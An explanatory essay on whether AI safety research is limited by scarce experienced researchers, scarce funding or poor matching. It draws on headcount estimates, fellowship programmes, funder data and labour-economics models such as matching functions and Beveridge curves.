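# Is AI safety research constrained by talent, funding or matching frictions?

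## Who does AI safety research, who pays and how people enter

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including catastrophe. The field is young and small. Since the mid-2010s, its funders, employers and researchers have argued about whether it is held back by a shortage of able researchers, a shortage of money, or difficulty matching people, projects and money. Donors who think researchers are scarce fund training, those who think money is scarce give to existing organisations, and those who think matching is the problem fund better recruiting.

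Estimates of how many people work in AI safety depend on how the term is defined. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, includes any work that reduces catastrophic risk from AI, technical or not. The best-known technical area is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. Other researchers work on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities or conduct) and control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its overseers). Non-technical work includes policy research, government work and advocacy. Some employers use a broader definition. OpenAI's (2026) call for its new safety fellowship lists ethics and privacy among the priority areas.

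### Employers and numbers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the most cited count, estimates that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work in September 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. One FTE is one full-time post or several part-time posts that add up to one. McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then checked each one's team page, LinkedIn and the names credited on its output. He calls each organisation's figure "an intuitive guess" based on those materials.

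His technical list shows 604 FTEs at organisations still active in 2025. Sorted by kind of employer, they fall out roughly like this:

| Employer | Technical FTEs | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | about 255 | METR (31), Apart Research (30), MATS (20) |
| Companies | about 165 | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), Goodfire (29) |
| Universities | about 135 | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), David Krueger's group (15) |
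| Government | about 50 | UK AI Security Institute (50) |

Nonprofits are the largest employer, with 255 people, which is one reason philanthropy is so prominent in the debate. Not all of these people do research, since around 80 work at organisations that mainly train or host other researchers. The largest non-technical employers are the European AI Office (50) and the Centre for the Governance of AI in London (40).

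The company row is the least reliable. McAleese included only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, and he inferred their size partly from published research. One reader of the post replied that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a much higher count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). She reportedly counted about 373 people working on safety at four leading companies, or 3.4 per cent of their staff, with around 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese's two lists give OpenAI 25. Olson's method is not public, but such a wide gap is probably due more to differences in whose job counts as "safety" than to hiring in the six months between the two counts.

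A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, thinks McAleese's totals are too low. Writing in a personal capacity, the grantmaker argued that they leave out staff at the AI companies and academics whose work bears on safety but who belong to no safety organisation. When another forum user projected from these totals that there would be about 1,400 FTEs in 2026, the grantmaker expected even that to be an underestimate. The list gives Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 technical FTEs, but a researcher there would have said 18.

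BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs introductory courses, has taught more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time AI safety roles. If the whole field had only 1,100 posts in 2025, BlueDot's former students would fill most of them. Either the field is much larger than that or "AI safety role" is defined broadly here, and probably both are true.

Other errors overstate the field's size or growth. The non-technical list includes 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the centre guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the risks in question. The fivefold rise in non-technical staff since 2022 also partly reflects a longer list. Organisations founded in 2021 or earlier account for about half of the 2025 total, and their current staff alone exceeds the 2022 figure of 100. They have grown since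 2022, but hardly by enough to explain the whole difference.

The doubling of technical staff in three years is believable, but the headcount itself could be off by a factor of two. Earlier estimates were no more precise. One for 2022, based on staff lists, gave a 90 per cent interval of 76 to 536 people for technical work alone. By spring 2026 nobody had published a full recount. Most of what follows uses a range of one to three thousand people, which is as precise as the evidence allows.

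### The way in

Few universities teach AI safety as a subject, so the field has built its own entry route. Newcomers typically start with a short course, such as BlueDot's, or a student group. They then do a fellowship, which offers weeks or months of mentored research, usually with a stipend. After that they take a job, start a doctorate or, quite often, do another fellowship. Some people enter directly from machine learning or government jobs, but organised recruitment has mattered. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60 per cent named a specific training or outreach project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. Coefficient Giving funds many such projects, so it has an interest in that result.

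The main fellowships differ a good deal in length and in what they ask of a fellow:

- MATS, which began as a part-time project run by Stanford students, now pairs fellows with mentors from many organisations, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS describes ten weeks in Berkeley or London with a stipend of $5,000 a month, housing and meals, and moved in 2026 to three cohorts a year.
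- The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. The company's researchers pitch projects and fellows choose among them. Anthropic counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025, over 35 per cent of whom (from past cohorts) then joined the company full time.
- The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is a pilot that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows get a stipend, computing support and mentors, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems.
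- Astra belongs to Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* offers about five months in person at $8,400 a month, and over 80 per cent of the first cohort now work full time in AI safety. The current round, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, runs from September 2026 to February 2027.
- SPAR is part-time and remote, and it takes undergraduates. SPAR offered more than 130 three-month projects in spring 2026, most of them needing between 5 and 20 hours a week.
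- Pivotal is small and selective: Pivotal reports 129 alumni over seven cohorts and an acceptance rate of around 3 per cent.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, runs a three-month fellowship in London for people starting careers in AI governance, which one applicant's *Programs Directory* calls its flagship.

These programmes overlap. OpenAI's fellows have desks at Constellation, and several of Astra's listed mentors, from OpenAI and Anthropic, take part through their own companies' fellowships. Fellows also move between programmes. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay traced alumni through LinkedIn and found 13 who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, and another 13 between GovAI and ERA, a research fellowship. The true numbers are likely higher, because the data cover only people who list their fellowships, and Clay warns that alumni tend to leave off the less prestigious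 ones.

Entry requirements are higher in practice than on paper. MATS welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience, and Anthropic requires neither a doctorate nor published papers. But *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, indicates that applicants in practice need some tangible research output to get in. Part-time schemes like SPAR give them a way to do research before they join a programme that teaches it.

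### Two thousand fellows a year

The fellowships have grown fast. When Anthropic announced its programme, it planned a pilot of 10 to 15 people. For 2026, Constellation and Kairos, a nonprofit that supports university groups, estimate that the field will train around 2,000 research fellows and only about 300 in other work, such as policy and operations. Another estimate from the same spring is 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows.

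On McAleese's figures, the whole field, technical and non-technical, grew from 400 to 1,100 FTEs in three years, or by about 230 a year. About 2,300 people finish fellowships in a single year, which is ten times that growth and about twice the 2025 workforce. Even if McAleese missed half the field throughout, there would still be five fellows for each new post.

The comparison exaggerates the shortage of posts. Someone who does SPAR in spring and MATS in autumn counts as two fellows but only one worker, and many fellows are students who go back to their degrees. Net growth also leaves out posts that open when people leave. Finally, not every fellow is training for safety work, since Anthropic's programme now has tracks in machine learning performance and reinforcement learning alongside its safety track (USC Viterbi, 2026).

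Even with generous allowances for all of this, the training programmes are producing candidates faster than the field has so far created jobs. The high placement rates that programmes advertise don't show whether the field can absorb these candidates, because those rates describe earlier and mostly smaller cohorts. Employers may lack money for salaries or senior people with time to supervise, or many fellows may finish below the standard that employers want.

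### Who pays

AI companies and governments pay their own safety staff. Philanthropy funds most of the nonprofits and fellowships, and some of the university work.

Most of that philanthropic money passes through Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, puts Coefficient Giving's share of outside funding for AI safety at about 60 per cent. The exact figure is unreliable, but people in the field commonly assume a share of over half. One drawback of depending on a single donor is that Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and organisations, as Coefficient Giving itself points out in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, an appeal to other philanthropists.

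Several smaller funders also support AI safety research. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and makes grants on their behalf. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled charitable fund, is known for small grants to individuals. Manifund gives budgets to chosen experts, who can make grants within days and without a committee. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports academic research on AI safety. Among governments, Britain stands out for funding outside researchers, through its AI Security Institute and its research agency ARIA.

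### How the common answer has changed

The field's view of its own main shortage has swung back and forth, usually following the money.

In November 2015 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours urged readers to think more about talent gaps than about funding gaps. His audience was the effective altruism movement, which tries to steer money and careers to where they do the most good, and from which much of the AI safety field grew. The movement had found very rich donors, chiefly Moskovitz and Tuna, before it found people for them to fund. The shortage was clear in AI, where only a few dozen people worked full time on the risks as late as 2017.

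Many readers took the advice, but some could not get hired. In February 2019 an anonymous applicant described on the effective altruism movement's forum a year of failed applications to the movement's organisations, and other readers replied with similar stories. They were complaining about effective altruist employers in general, including AI safety groups, but their accounts were an early sign that "talent gap" could refer to applicants who didn't meet employers' standards as well as to unfilled jobs.

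Then for a few months money seemed almost unlimited. The Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, much of it for work on AI and other long-term risks. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned, and grantees lost promised money or worried they would have to return what they had already received.

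The next complaints were about funding. During 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding a number of areas, and by the end of the year organisations that had relied on it were asking the public for donations, including Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong.

By 2026, organisations in the field were naming different constraints on AI safety research. MATS advertised its autumn cohort by claiming that reducing AI risk is among the world's most "talent-constrained challenges". Coefficient Giving told donors that the same work was "profoundly underfunded", but one of its grantmakers wrote that the team felt more constrained by finding and creating things to fund than by money. In the spring, 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that donations to safety work would surge if Anthropic, many of whose staff have ties to effective altruism, went public. *Inside Anthropic's culture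 clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by late November Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion and was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it.

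## What it means to say that one input is the constraint

MATS and Coefficient Giving could both be right about what AI safety lacks, since an extra researcher and an extra dollar can each be worth a lot. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input, with the other inputs held fixed, its marginal value. Saying that one input is *the* binding constraint is a stronger claim because it compares inputs. Someone who says funding is the binding constraint is claiming that another $100,000 for research salaries would add more research than the same amount spent on finding or training people.

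80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) distinguished loosely between causes where more money buys substantial progress and causes where the bottleneck is finding people with a specific set of skills. Three years later, the organisation thought this idea had caused enough confusion to need correcting. According to its *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, an organisation is talent-constrained when a person who could take an important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning money elsewhere and donating. This definition compares marginal values, but the result depends, oddly, on what the candidate could earn. An organisation that needs a chief operating officer will look less talent-constrained than one that needs a community organiser, because operating officers could afford larger donations.

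### Forty supervisors and two hundred juniors

Take an imaginary research field with 40 senior researchers, each able to supervise three juniors, and 200 juniors who are good enough to hire. Everyone earns the same salary, and the seniors draw theirs first. The number of juniors at work is then the smallest of four numbers:

juniors at work = min(salaries − 40, 3 × 40, 200, juniors that recruiters can vet)

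Suppose a field has 40 senior researchers, who together have time to supervise 120 juniors. With money for 100 salaries, the field can employ only 60 juniors, so funding is the constraint. With money for 200 salaries, it can employ 120 juniors, for a total staff of 160, and the constraint is the seniors' time for supervision. If recruiters can vet only enough people to fill 90 of those 120 junior places, the field employs 130 people and selection is the constraint.

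| | Money for 100 salaries | Money for 200 salaries | Money for 200, vetting for 90 juniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 160 | 130 |
| Unspent salaries | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| Supervised places left empty | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Able juniors without work | 140 | 80 | 110 |
| Staff added by one more salary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff added by one more senior | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Staff added by vetting for one more hire | 0 | 0 | 1 |

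At least 80 able juniors are out of work in every case, so having many rejected applicants does not by itself favour any of the three views. In the third case, the 110 juniors without work would complain of a lack of money, while funders with money left for 70 more salaries would complain of a lack of people.

Each remedy works only until something else becomes the constraint. Starting from 100 salaries, each additional salary adds one researcher up to the 160th, and further salaries add nobody. Starting from 200 salaries, each additional senior adds four researchers until there are 50 seniors and 200 staff, when funding becomes the constraint again. A donor with a large sum therefore needs to know how much they can give before funding stops being the constraint.

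The third case also shows why the definition has to include how hard each input is to get. One more senior and one more vetted junior each add one researcher, but the senior is probably much harder to get.

Development economists use "binding constraint" in the same sense. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco argue in *Growth Diagnostics* (2005) that governments should start with the reform that would help most, rather than work through a long list. They give each obstacle to growth a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which measures how much welfare would rise if the obstacle shrank slightly. An obstacle that does not bind, like the limit on salaries once the field has money for 200, has a λ of zero. Governments should tackle the obstacle with the largest λ, even if another looks larger. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily may gain almost nothing by scrapping the tax if its firms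 have little they want to invest in. Similarly, doubling the intake of an AI safety fellowship that accepts only 3 per cent of applicants would achieve little if no one could supervise the graduates in their first jobs.

Their full expression has a second term. For an obstacle j of size τⱼ, the effect on welfare u is

du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂gᵢ/∂τⱼ

where gᵢ is the gap between what activity i is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who decide whether to do it. The first term is the direct effect. The second adds up the side effects on every other activity where such a gap exists, and these can shrink the gain or even turn it into a loss. Hausmann and colleagues think most side effects are too hard to predict, and so they recommend looking for direct effects large enough to outweigh them.

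Something similar happens in the imaginary field if senior researchers do the recruiting. Suppose four of them stop supervising to read applications. Supervised places fall from 120 to 108, so better vetting can add at most 18 juniors instead of 30. The case is realistic, since mentors at MATS choose their own fellows.

### When one input can partly replace another

The example so far works like a factory line, where only speeding up the slowest machine increases output. Research is more flexible, because a senior researcher can take on a fourth or fifth junior and supervise all of them a little less well, and some juniors need hardly any help.

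Suppose that a senior's fourth and fifth juniors each get half as much done as the first three. With money for 200 salaries and no limit on vetting, the 40 previously unused salaries now pay for 40 more juniors, and output rises from the equivalent of 160 researchers to 180. One more salary would add 0.5, while one more senior, with a salary, would add 2.5, of which 1 is the senior's own work and 1.5 comes from moving three juniors out of crowded teams. Supervision is still the scarcer input, but more money now also raises output.

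A sensible funder in this field would pay up to five salaries, including the senior's own, to bring in one more senior. At that price, a dollar spent on seniors buys as much output as a dollar spent on juniors. The general rule is to divide each input's marginal value by its price and move money towards the input with the highest ratio until the ratios are equal.

If funders followed this rule well, no input would stand out as the constraint, and the debate between the three views would be about small differences. Anyone who thinks the field is badly short of one input therefore needs to explain why funders have not already shifted their money towards it. One plausible reason is that a senior researcher takes years to train, whatever the budget. Another is that other donors may be too small to correct the mistakes of a funder as dominant as Coefficient Giving.

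In its 2018 article, 80,000 Hours similarly says that most fields are somewhat constrained by many inputs at once. Several organisations in its survey that year said they were short of neither money nor skilled applicants, perhaps because their managers could not handle more staff. An organisation whose plan is simple but requires many rare, expensive specialists could be short of both. The article also advises naming the missing skill instead of saying "talent", which suggests that any gifted person could fill the gap.

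### The matching function and the Beveridge curve

Vetting entered the example as a hard limit of 90 hires. Labour economists usually treat search as a gradual process and describe it with a matching function, a formula that gives the number of hires from the number of people looking and the number of open posts. Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides made it central to the theory of unemployment in the early 1980s, and they shared the 2010 Nobel prize in economics for their work on markets with search frictions. The standard version is

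M = A · U^a · V^(1−a)

where M is hires per month, U is the number of people looking, V is the number of vacancies, and A is matching efficiency. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1, so doubling both seekers and vacancies doubles hires. When Petrongolo and Pissarides (2001), in *Looking into the Black Box*, surveyed attempts to estimate the function, they found that this form fitted most countries' data well, with a plausible a of 0.5 to 0.7.

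Dividing hires by U gives a seeker's monthly chance of finding a job, A · (V/U)^(1−a). Dividing by V gives a vacancy's monthly chance of being filled, A · (V/U)^(−a). Apart from A, both depend only on V/U, which economists call market tightness. In a tight market, with many vacancies per seeker, seekers find jobs more easily and employers have more trouble filling vacancies. Adding seekers lowers each seeker's chance of finding a job. If a is 0.5, one per cent more seekers with the same number of vacancies produces only half a per cent more hires.

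Suppose the imaginary field has 200 juniors looking and 120 funded places open, new arrivals keep both numbers steady, a is 0.5 and A is 0.2. The average wait is then one divided by the monthly chance of a match. The table shows what happens if matching efficiency halves or if funders halve the number of places.

| | Starting point | Worse matching (A = 0.1) | Lower demand (60 places) |
|---|---|---|---|
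| Hires per month | 31 | 15 | 22 |
| Average wait for a junior | 6.5 months | 12.9 months | 9.1 months |
| Average time to fill a place | 3.9 months | 7.7 months | 2.7 months |

Juniors wait longer in both bad cases, so we can't tell from their complaints whether the problem is a matching friction or a shortage of funded jobs. We can distinguish the two by how long it takes to fill a place. This time doubles when matching gets worse, but it falls when demand falls, because more juniors compete for each place.

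The Beveridge curve shows the same difference on a graph, with unemployment on one axis and vacancies on the other. It slopes downwards because vacancies are usually plentiful when unemployment is low. A fall in demand moves the market along the curve, to fewer vacancies and more unemployment. When A falls, the whole curve shifts outwards, so there is more unemployment at each level of vacancies.

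The presence of many job seekers alongside many vacancies does not prove that matching is poor. In *The Shifting Reasons for Beveridge Curve Shifts*, Barlevy, Faberman and colleagues (2024) warn that the Beveridge curve, which plots vacancies against unemployment, is a poor guide to policy unless one knows why it moved. In the United States it moved outwards by about three percentage points of unemployment from 1970. They attribute this to more people flowing into unemployment, many of them women and young baby boomers who had recently entered the workforce. AI safety has also had a surge of entrants, through the fellowships, which would push the curve outwards even if employers matched people to posts as well as ever.

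Vacancy counts can also understate a shortage of talent. When posts become harder to fill, advertising them becomes less worthwhile, so employers advertise fewer. An AI safety group that has given up on finding a research lead may not list the post on its website.

A third difficulty is that A includes everything that affects hiring besides the numbers of seekers and vacancies. Petrongolo and Pissarides note that the matching function captures the effect of frictions, usually without specifying their source. After the 2008 financial crisis, measured matching efficiency in the United States fell for several reasons. Barlevy and colleagues report estimates that weaker recruiting by employers, including higher hiring standards, added about two percentage points to unemployment in 2010, and that a mismatch between the unemployed and the available jobs added about one. Some people had also lost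 skills and contacts during long spells out of work. All of this lowers A, but only part of it is friction in the sense of suitable, willing workers and employers failing to find each other.

### Many applicants beside unfilled posts

Suppose someone surveys the imaginary field and finds 90 junior places filled, 30 empty and 110 applicants turned away. These numbers fit the third case above, in which all 200 juniors were good enough but recruiters ran out of time. They fit equally well if only 90 of the 200 were good enough and recruiters found them all.

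In the second situation, a grade mismatch, there are many applicants and many open posts at once because the applicants lack the skills the posts need. This is a shortage of qualified people, so remedies for matching frictions don't help. Extra recruiters, who could add as many as 30 researchers in the first situation, would add none here. Training would help, though in the first situation it would mostly lengthen the queue. A funder who mistakes one situation for the other could spend a lot before noticing.

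Grade mismatch also explains how a field can be short of people while rejecting most applicants. In the earlier case with money for 200 salaries and no trouble with vetting, employers can afford 40 more salaries, enough for ten seniors and the 30 juniors they would supervise. They advertise the ten senior posts, but 80 unemployed juniors apply. 80,000 Hours gives a rough calculation of why a shortage helps applicants so little. A typical application process accepts 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, so an employer three times keener than average to hire would still accept only 3 to 30 per cent.

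Economists can measure one kind of mismatch well. Şahin, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Mismatch Unemployment*, asked how many hires the United States was losing because people were looking for work in the wrong occupation, industry or place. They divided the labour market into sectors and compared actual hires with those that a planner would get by moving job seekers freely between sectors. If matching works equally well in every sector and all jobs are equally productive, the share of hires lost is

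1 − Σᵢ (Vᵢ/V)^(1−a) · (Uᵢ/U)^a

where Vᵢ/V is sector i's share of vacancies and Uᵢ/U is its share of seekers. The result is zero when the two shares agree in every sector, and it approaches one as seekers and vacancies separate completely. Suppose that 150 of the 200 juniors want to work on interpretability and 50 on evaluations, while 30 of the 120 places are in interpretability and 90 in evaluations. With a at 0.5, the loss is about 13 per cent, or 27 hires a month where there could have been 31. This is a fairly small loss for such a lopsided field, because the juniors in the less popular area find places quickly.

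The American unemployment rate rose by 5.4 percentage points between 2006 and October 2009. Şahin and colleagues found that mismatch between detailed occupations explained 1.6 points of the rise and mismatch between industries explained 0.75. Geography played no apparent role. They treat these figures as upper limits for the categories they used, because their calculation assumes that a builder can become a nurse at no training cost, but finer categories would reveal more mismatch.

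The measure's main weakness for AI safety is that it cannot detect a skill gap between people and posts with the same label. Şahin and colleagues use the example of web developers in Santa Clara county, California. If there were many vacancies and many job seekers, the measure would show low mismatch even if the technology had changed and none of the seekers could do the work. "Alignment researcher" is at least as broad a label, covering both someone who has finished one fellowship and someone who has led a team for years. Sorting the field by research area would show whether newcomers crowd into interpretability, but not whether they are good enough for the posts.

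Tracking what happens to the rejected applicants gives better evidence. If many of the 110 soon do good work for comparable employers, the first employers probably overlooked them, or lacked the money or supervisors to take them. If nearly all fall short wherever they apply, grade mismatch is more likely. Even this test can mislead, because employers may all make the same mistakes in selection, and a promising newcomer who gets no supervision for two years may never become good enough.

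### What each view predicts

Outsiders could, at least in principle, observe different things depending on which of the three views is right. The first column covers a shortage of experienced researchers and leaders, since few would argue in 2026 that the field lacks beginners.

| | Experienced people are scarce | Money is scarce | Matching is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | High and rising for senior staff, with a wide gap to juniors | Low for the work, with staff leaving for richer employers | Uneven, with similar people earning very different amounts |
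| Unfilled posts | Mostly senior, and open despite many applicants | Few, because employers do not advertise posts they cannot fund | At every level, while suitable people are looking |
| Unspent money | Funders and employers have some they cannot use well | None to spare, and funders reject or cut good proposals | Some, while good projects go without |
| Time to hire | Long for senior posts, short for junior ones | Short, because strong candidates compete for each post | Long at every level |
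| Rejected applicants | Most fall short elsewhere too, until they gain experience | Many were good enough, and employers would hire them with more money | Many were good enough, and some soon do well elsewhere |

Two of the rows are the most informative. Unspent money is evidence against a general shortage of funds, and able applicants among those rejected are evidence against a simple shortage of skill. A field with both would seem to have poor matching, but a shortage of supervisors would produce the same two signs, as it does in the imaginary field with money for 200 salaries. Junior posts fill quickly when there are too few supervisors and stay open when matching is poor, which distinguishes the two cases.

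Pay is a weaker sign. AI companies want many of the same people for commercial reasons, so high pay for experienced researchers may be poor evidence of what safety work needs. Nonprofits may also hold one salary down to avoid raising all the others. Unspent money can be misleading too, because a foundation may be saving it for later years. It is better evidence when a funder planned to spend a certain amount this year but could not find enough good projects.

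Different parts of the field may face different constraints. A large nonprofit can spend a year looking for a research director whose salary it has already budgeted, while an independent researcher whose work it admires runs out of money for rent.

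## The case that experienced researchers and leaders are scarce

People who hold this view are thinking of jobs like that research director's. They think the field lacks people who can choose a research direction, notice when a junior researcher's project is going wrong, and run a team.

John Teichman of MATS made the fullest recent case after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. He argues that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, and that extra money does not raise that number. Organisations that cannot spare the time to train anyone hire only people who need very little supervision, most of whom are experienced. Juniors who would have become good after a year of close guidance do not get it, so the field has fewer senior researchers later.

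A bad hire also does more harm when supervision is scarce, so employers want strong evidence about each candidate. They trust their own experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague they know, more than credentials, interviews and even publications. They give little weight to ordinary academic references because, in a phrase Teichman quotes, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships help because a mentor watches each fellow work for months, but some employers told Teichman that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

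A 2025 MATS survey of alumni gives some support to the point about references. In it, 21 people said a mentor's reference had helped their careers, and 32 said better research or technical skills had. Only 123 alumni replied, and successful alumni were probably more likely to reply.

Teichman calls his study a synthesis of impressions. MATS chose the organisations, few of the interviews concerned governance, and he rarely gives the number of interviewees who held a given opinion. The interviewees were describing their own hiring, so a manager who overlooks good applicants will honestly report that good applicants are rare. MATS's main work is training researchers, and it ended the report with a request for donations. The main finding is not especially convenient for MATS, though, because most of its fellows are the juniors whom employers say they have no time to supervise.

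Two of his findings don't fit the general picture. Some large organisations had senior staff with time to spare but could not hire because of internal headcount limits. The AI companies also use their own software engineers for many of the jobs building safety measures into their products, since this work requires years of industry experience and outsiders cannot practise it.

### What employers wanted in 2024

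MATS had asked similar questions about eighteen months earlier. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues, draws on 31 interviews. The team wanted to check a claim they kept hearing, that AI safety is mainly short of research leadership, and found it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there the missing skill was often managing people.

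They sorted researchers into three types. Connectors think up new research directions and link theory to experiment. Iterators run experiments quickly and well within an existing direction. Amplifiers know enough of the science to follow it but are best at managing people and projects.

| Employer | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
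| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research, as its funders see it | Iterators | Connectors |

Almost nobody wanted more Connectors, although many aspiring ones applied to MATS. Most small organisations had grown around one founder's ideas and needed people to carry them out. According to yams, interviewees often asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

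A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The criticism is fair, because someone with a new research direction may be most useful in an organisation that does not exist yet, and no current employer will advertise that job. The 2024 survey is therefore better evidence about vacancies than about what the field is missing.

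In late 2025 employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations Teichman spoke to expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine experiments. He had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up.

A researcher on Anthropic's interpretability team said in response to the 2024 report that managers were the team's most important hire, because management capacity was likely to limit its growth. MATS replied that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators. If the manager deserves credit for about half of the team's output, they are worth 2.5 to 5 ordinary employees.

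According to the same reply, Anthropic would probably respond to a severe shortage by asking less of its managers, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people managers from research leads. A research lead who no longer handles leave requests and performance reviews can guide more juniors. The number of juniors each senior can guide therefore depends partly on how the work is organised, so Teichman's limit may be less firm than his interviewees believe.

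### Generalists and founders

In spring 2026 Kairos and Constellation argued that the worst shortage was of people outside research, whom they call generalists: programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff, grantmakers and heads of organisations. They counted about 7 fellowships for such work and more than 20 for research. They also reported that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research post may get hundreds of applications but only zero to five from qualified people. Their evidence was their own hiring experience and conversations with about 30 senior leaders, and they published their argument to announce a new programme for generalists.

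The count of fellowships is weak evidence, because training favors researchers over generalists about as much as the job market does. Kairos and Constellation expect generalists to make up a little over a tenth of fellows in 2026. They estimate that today's workforce has a few hundred generalists and a few thousand researchers, which is roughly the same ratio.

The lack of qualified applicants is better evidence, but it depends on the definition of "qualified". Kairos and Constellation require strong commitment to the mission and good knowledge of the field as well as general competence. They accept that an outsider can do the accounts or the legal work, but they want programme managers who already understand AI safety, and few experienced managers do.

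Some of those managers are trying to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on interviews with 18 professionals who were trying to do so and seven people who lead or recruit for AI safety organisations. The professionals had 15 years' experience on average, and most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified straight away. Another organisation gave work trials to people with impressive operations careers and was surprised by how badly they did. It is therefore unclear how many of these applicants could do the jobs, and the interviews can't establish this because most participants had responded to an earlier article about hiring problems.

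Ryan Kidd of MATS defines the gap more narrowly. He told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that MATS hires only 2 to 3 per cent of applicants for its operations jobs and sees no shortage of qualified applicants. He thinks the shortage is of Amplifiers, who resemble technical programme managers at software companies and can both read a research paper and run a project. Research managers at MATS mostly come from academic research, data science or start-ups. Kidd says there is no good training programme for Amplifiers yet.

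Kidd also thinks founders are scarce. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), which he wrote with ChatGPT and calls "a lot of hot takes", he argues that researchers get the highest status and pay in AI safety, so people who could start organisations do research instead. He thinks the field's growth is limited mainly by a shortage of founders and training programmes, because a new organisation creates jobs for many others.

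His critics doubted that this kind of growth would help. A commenter with long experience in grantmaking pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the nonprofit FAR.AI could already take on many people. He thought the best organisations came from founders who had developed their own understanding of the problem, usually by writing about it at length, and that young people urged to found something "in AI safety" might end up selling training material to AI companies. Another commenter argued that multiplier effects are easy to overestimate, because the people a founder recruits tend to drift towards easier and less useful problems.

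Neither side has much data. In winter 2023–24, mentors at MATS judged that nine of the 56 scholars they assessed from a single cohort (16 per cent) could found a new research organisation. If the same share held for the 446 alumni whom the Cognitive Revolution podcast reported in January 2026, about 70 would be potential founders. Mentors may have overestimated, since they risk nothing by being generous in such a survey, but even half that number would suggest a shortage of willingness to try, or of backing for those who do. Kidd himself says that researchers have a standard path to funding, which is to publish a good paper and get a reference from a leading figure, but that founders do not.

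### What a good supervisor is worth

All of this assumes that senior people greatly improve the work of those around them. Economists and sociologists have tested that assumption in older sciences, where records cover whole careers.

Fabian Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) estimates how the quality of a department's professors affects its doctoral students' careers, using the Nazi government's dismissals of 1933 and 1934. The government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors, including about 18 per cent of Germany's mathematics professors. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while many other universities lost none. Students who had already started their doctorates had not chosen their departments with the dismissals in mind, so Waldinger could compare those who lost eminent teachers with those who did not. He estimated that a one standard deviation increase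 in a department's average quality, measured by its professors' citations, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points.

The dismissals also left more students per remaining professor, and Waldinger found little sign that this hurt the students. His finding somewhat weakens the claim that each senior can supervise only a few juniors. If it held in AI safety, it would make sense to give the best mentors more fellows before recruiting weaker mentors. But doctoral students in 1930s mathematics worked largely alone, and juniors who run experiments on AI models may need more frequent help.

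In a second study, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger looked at established physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs while department colleagues lost theirs. The output of those who stayed did not measurably fall, even when the colleagues they lost were outstanding. Together the two studies suggest that eminent scientists matter most to people who are still learning.

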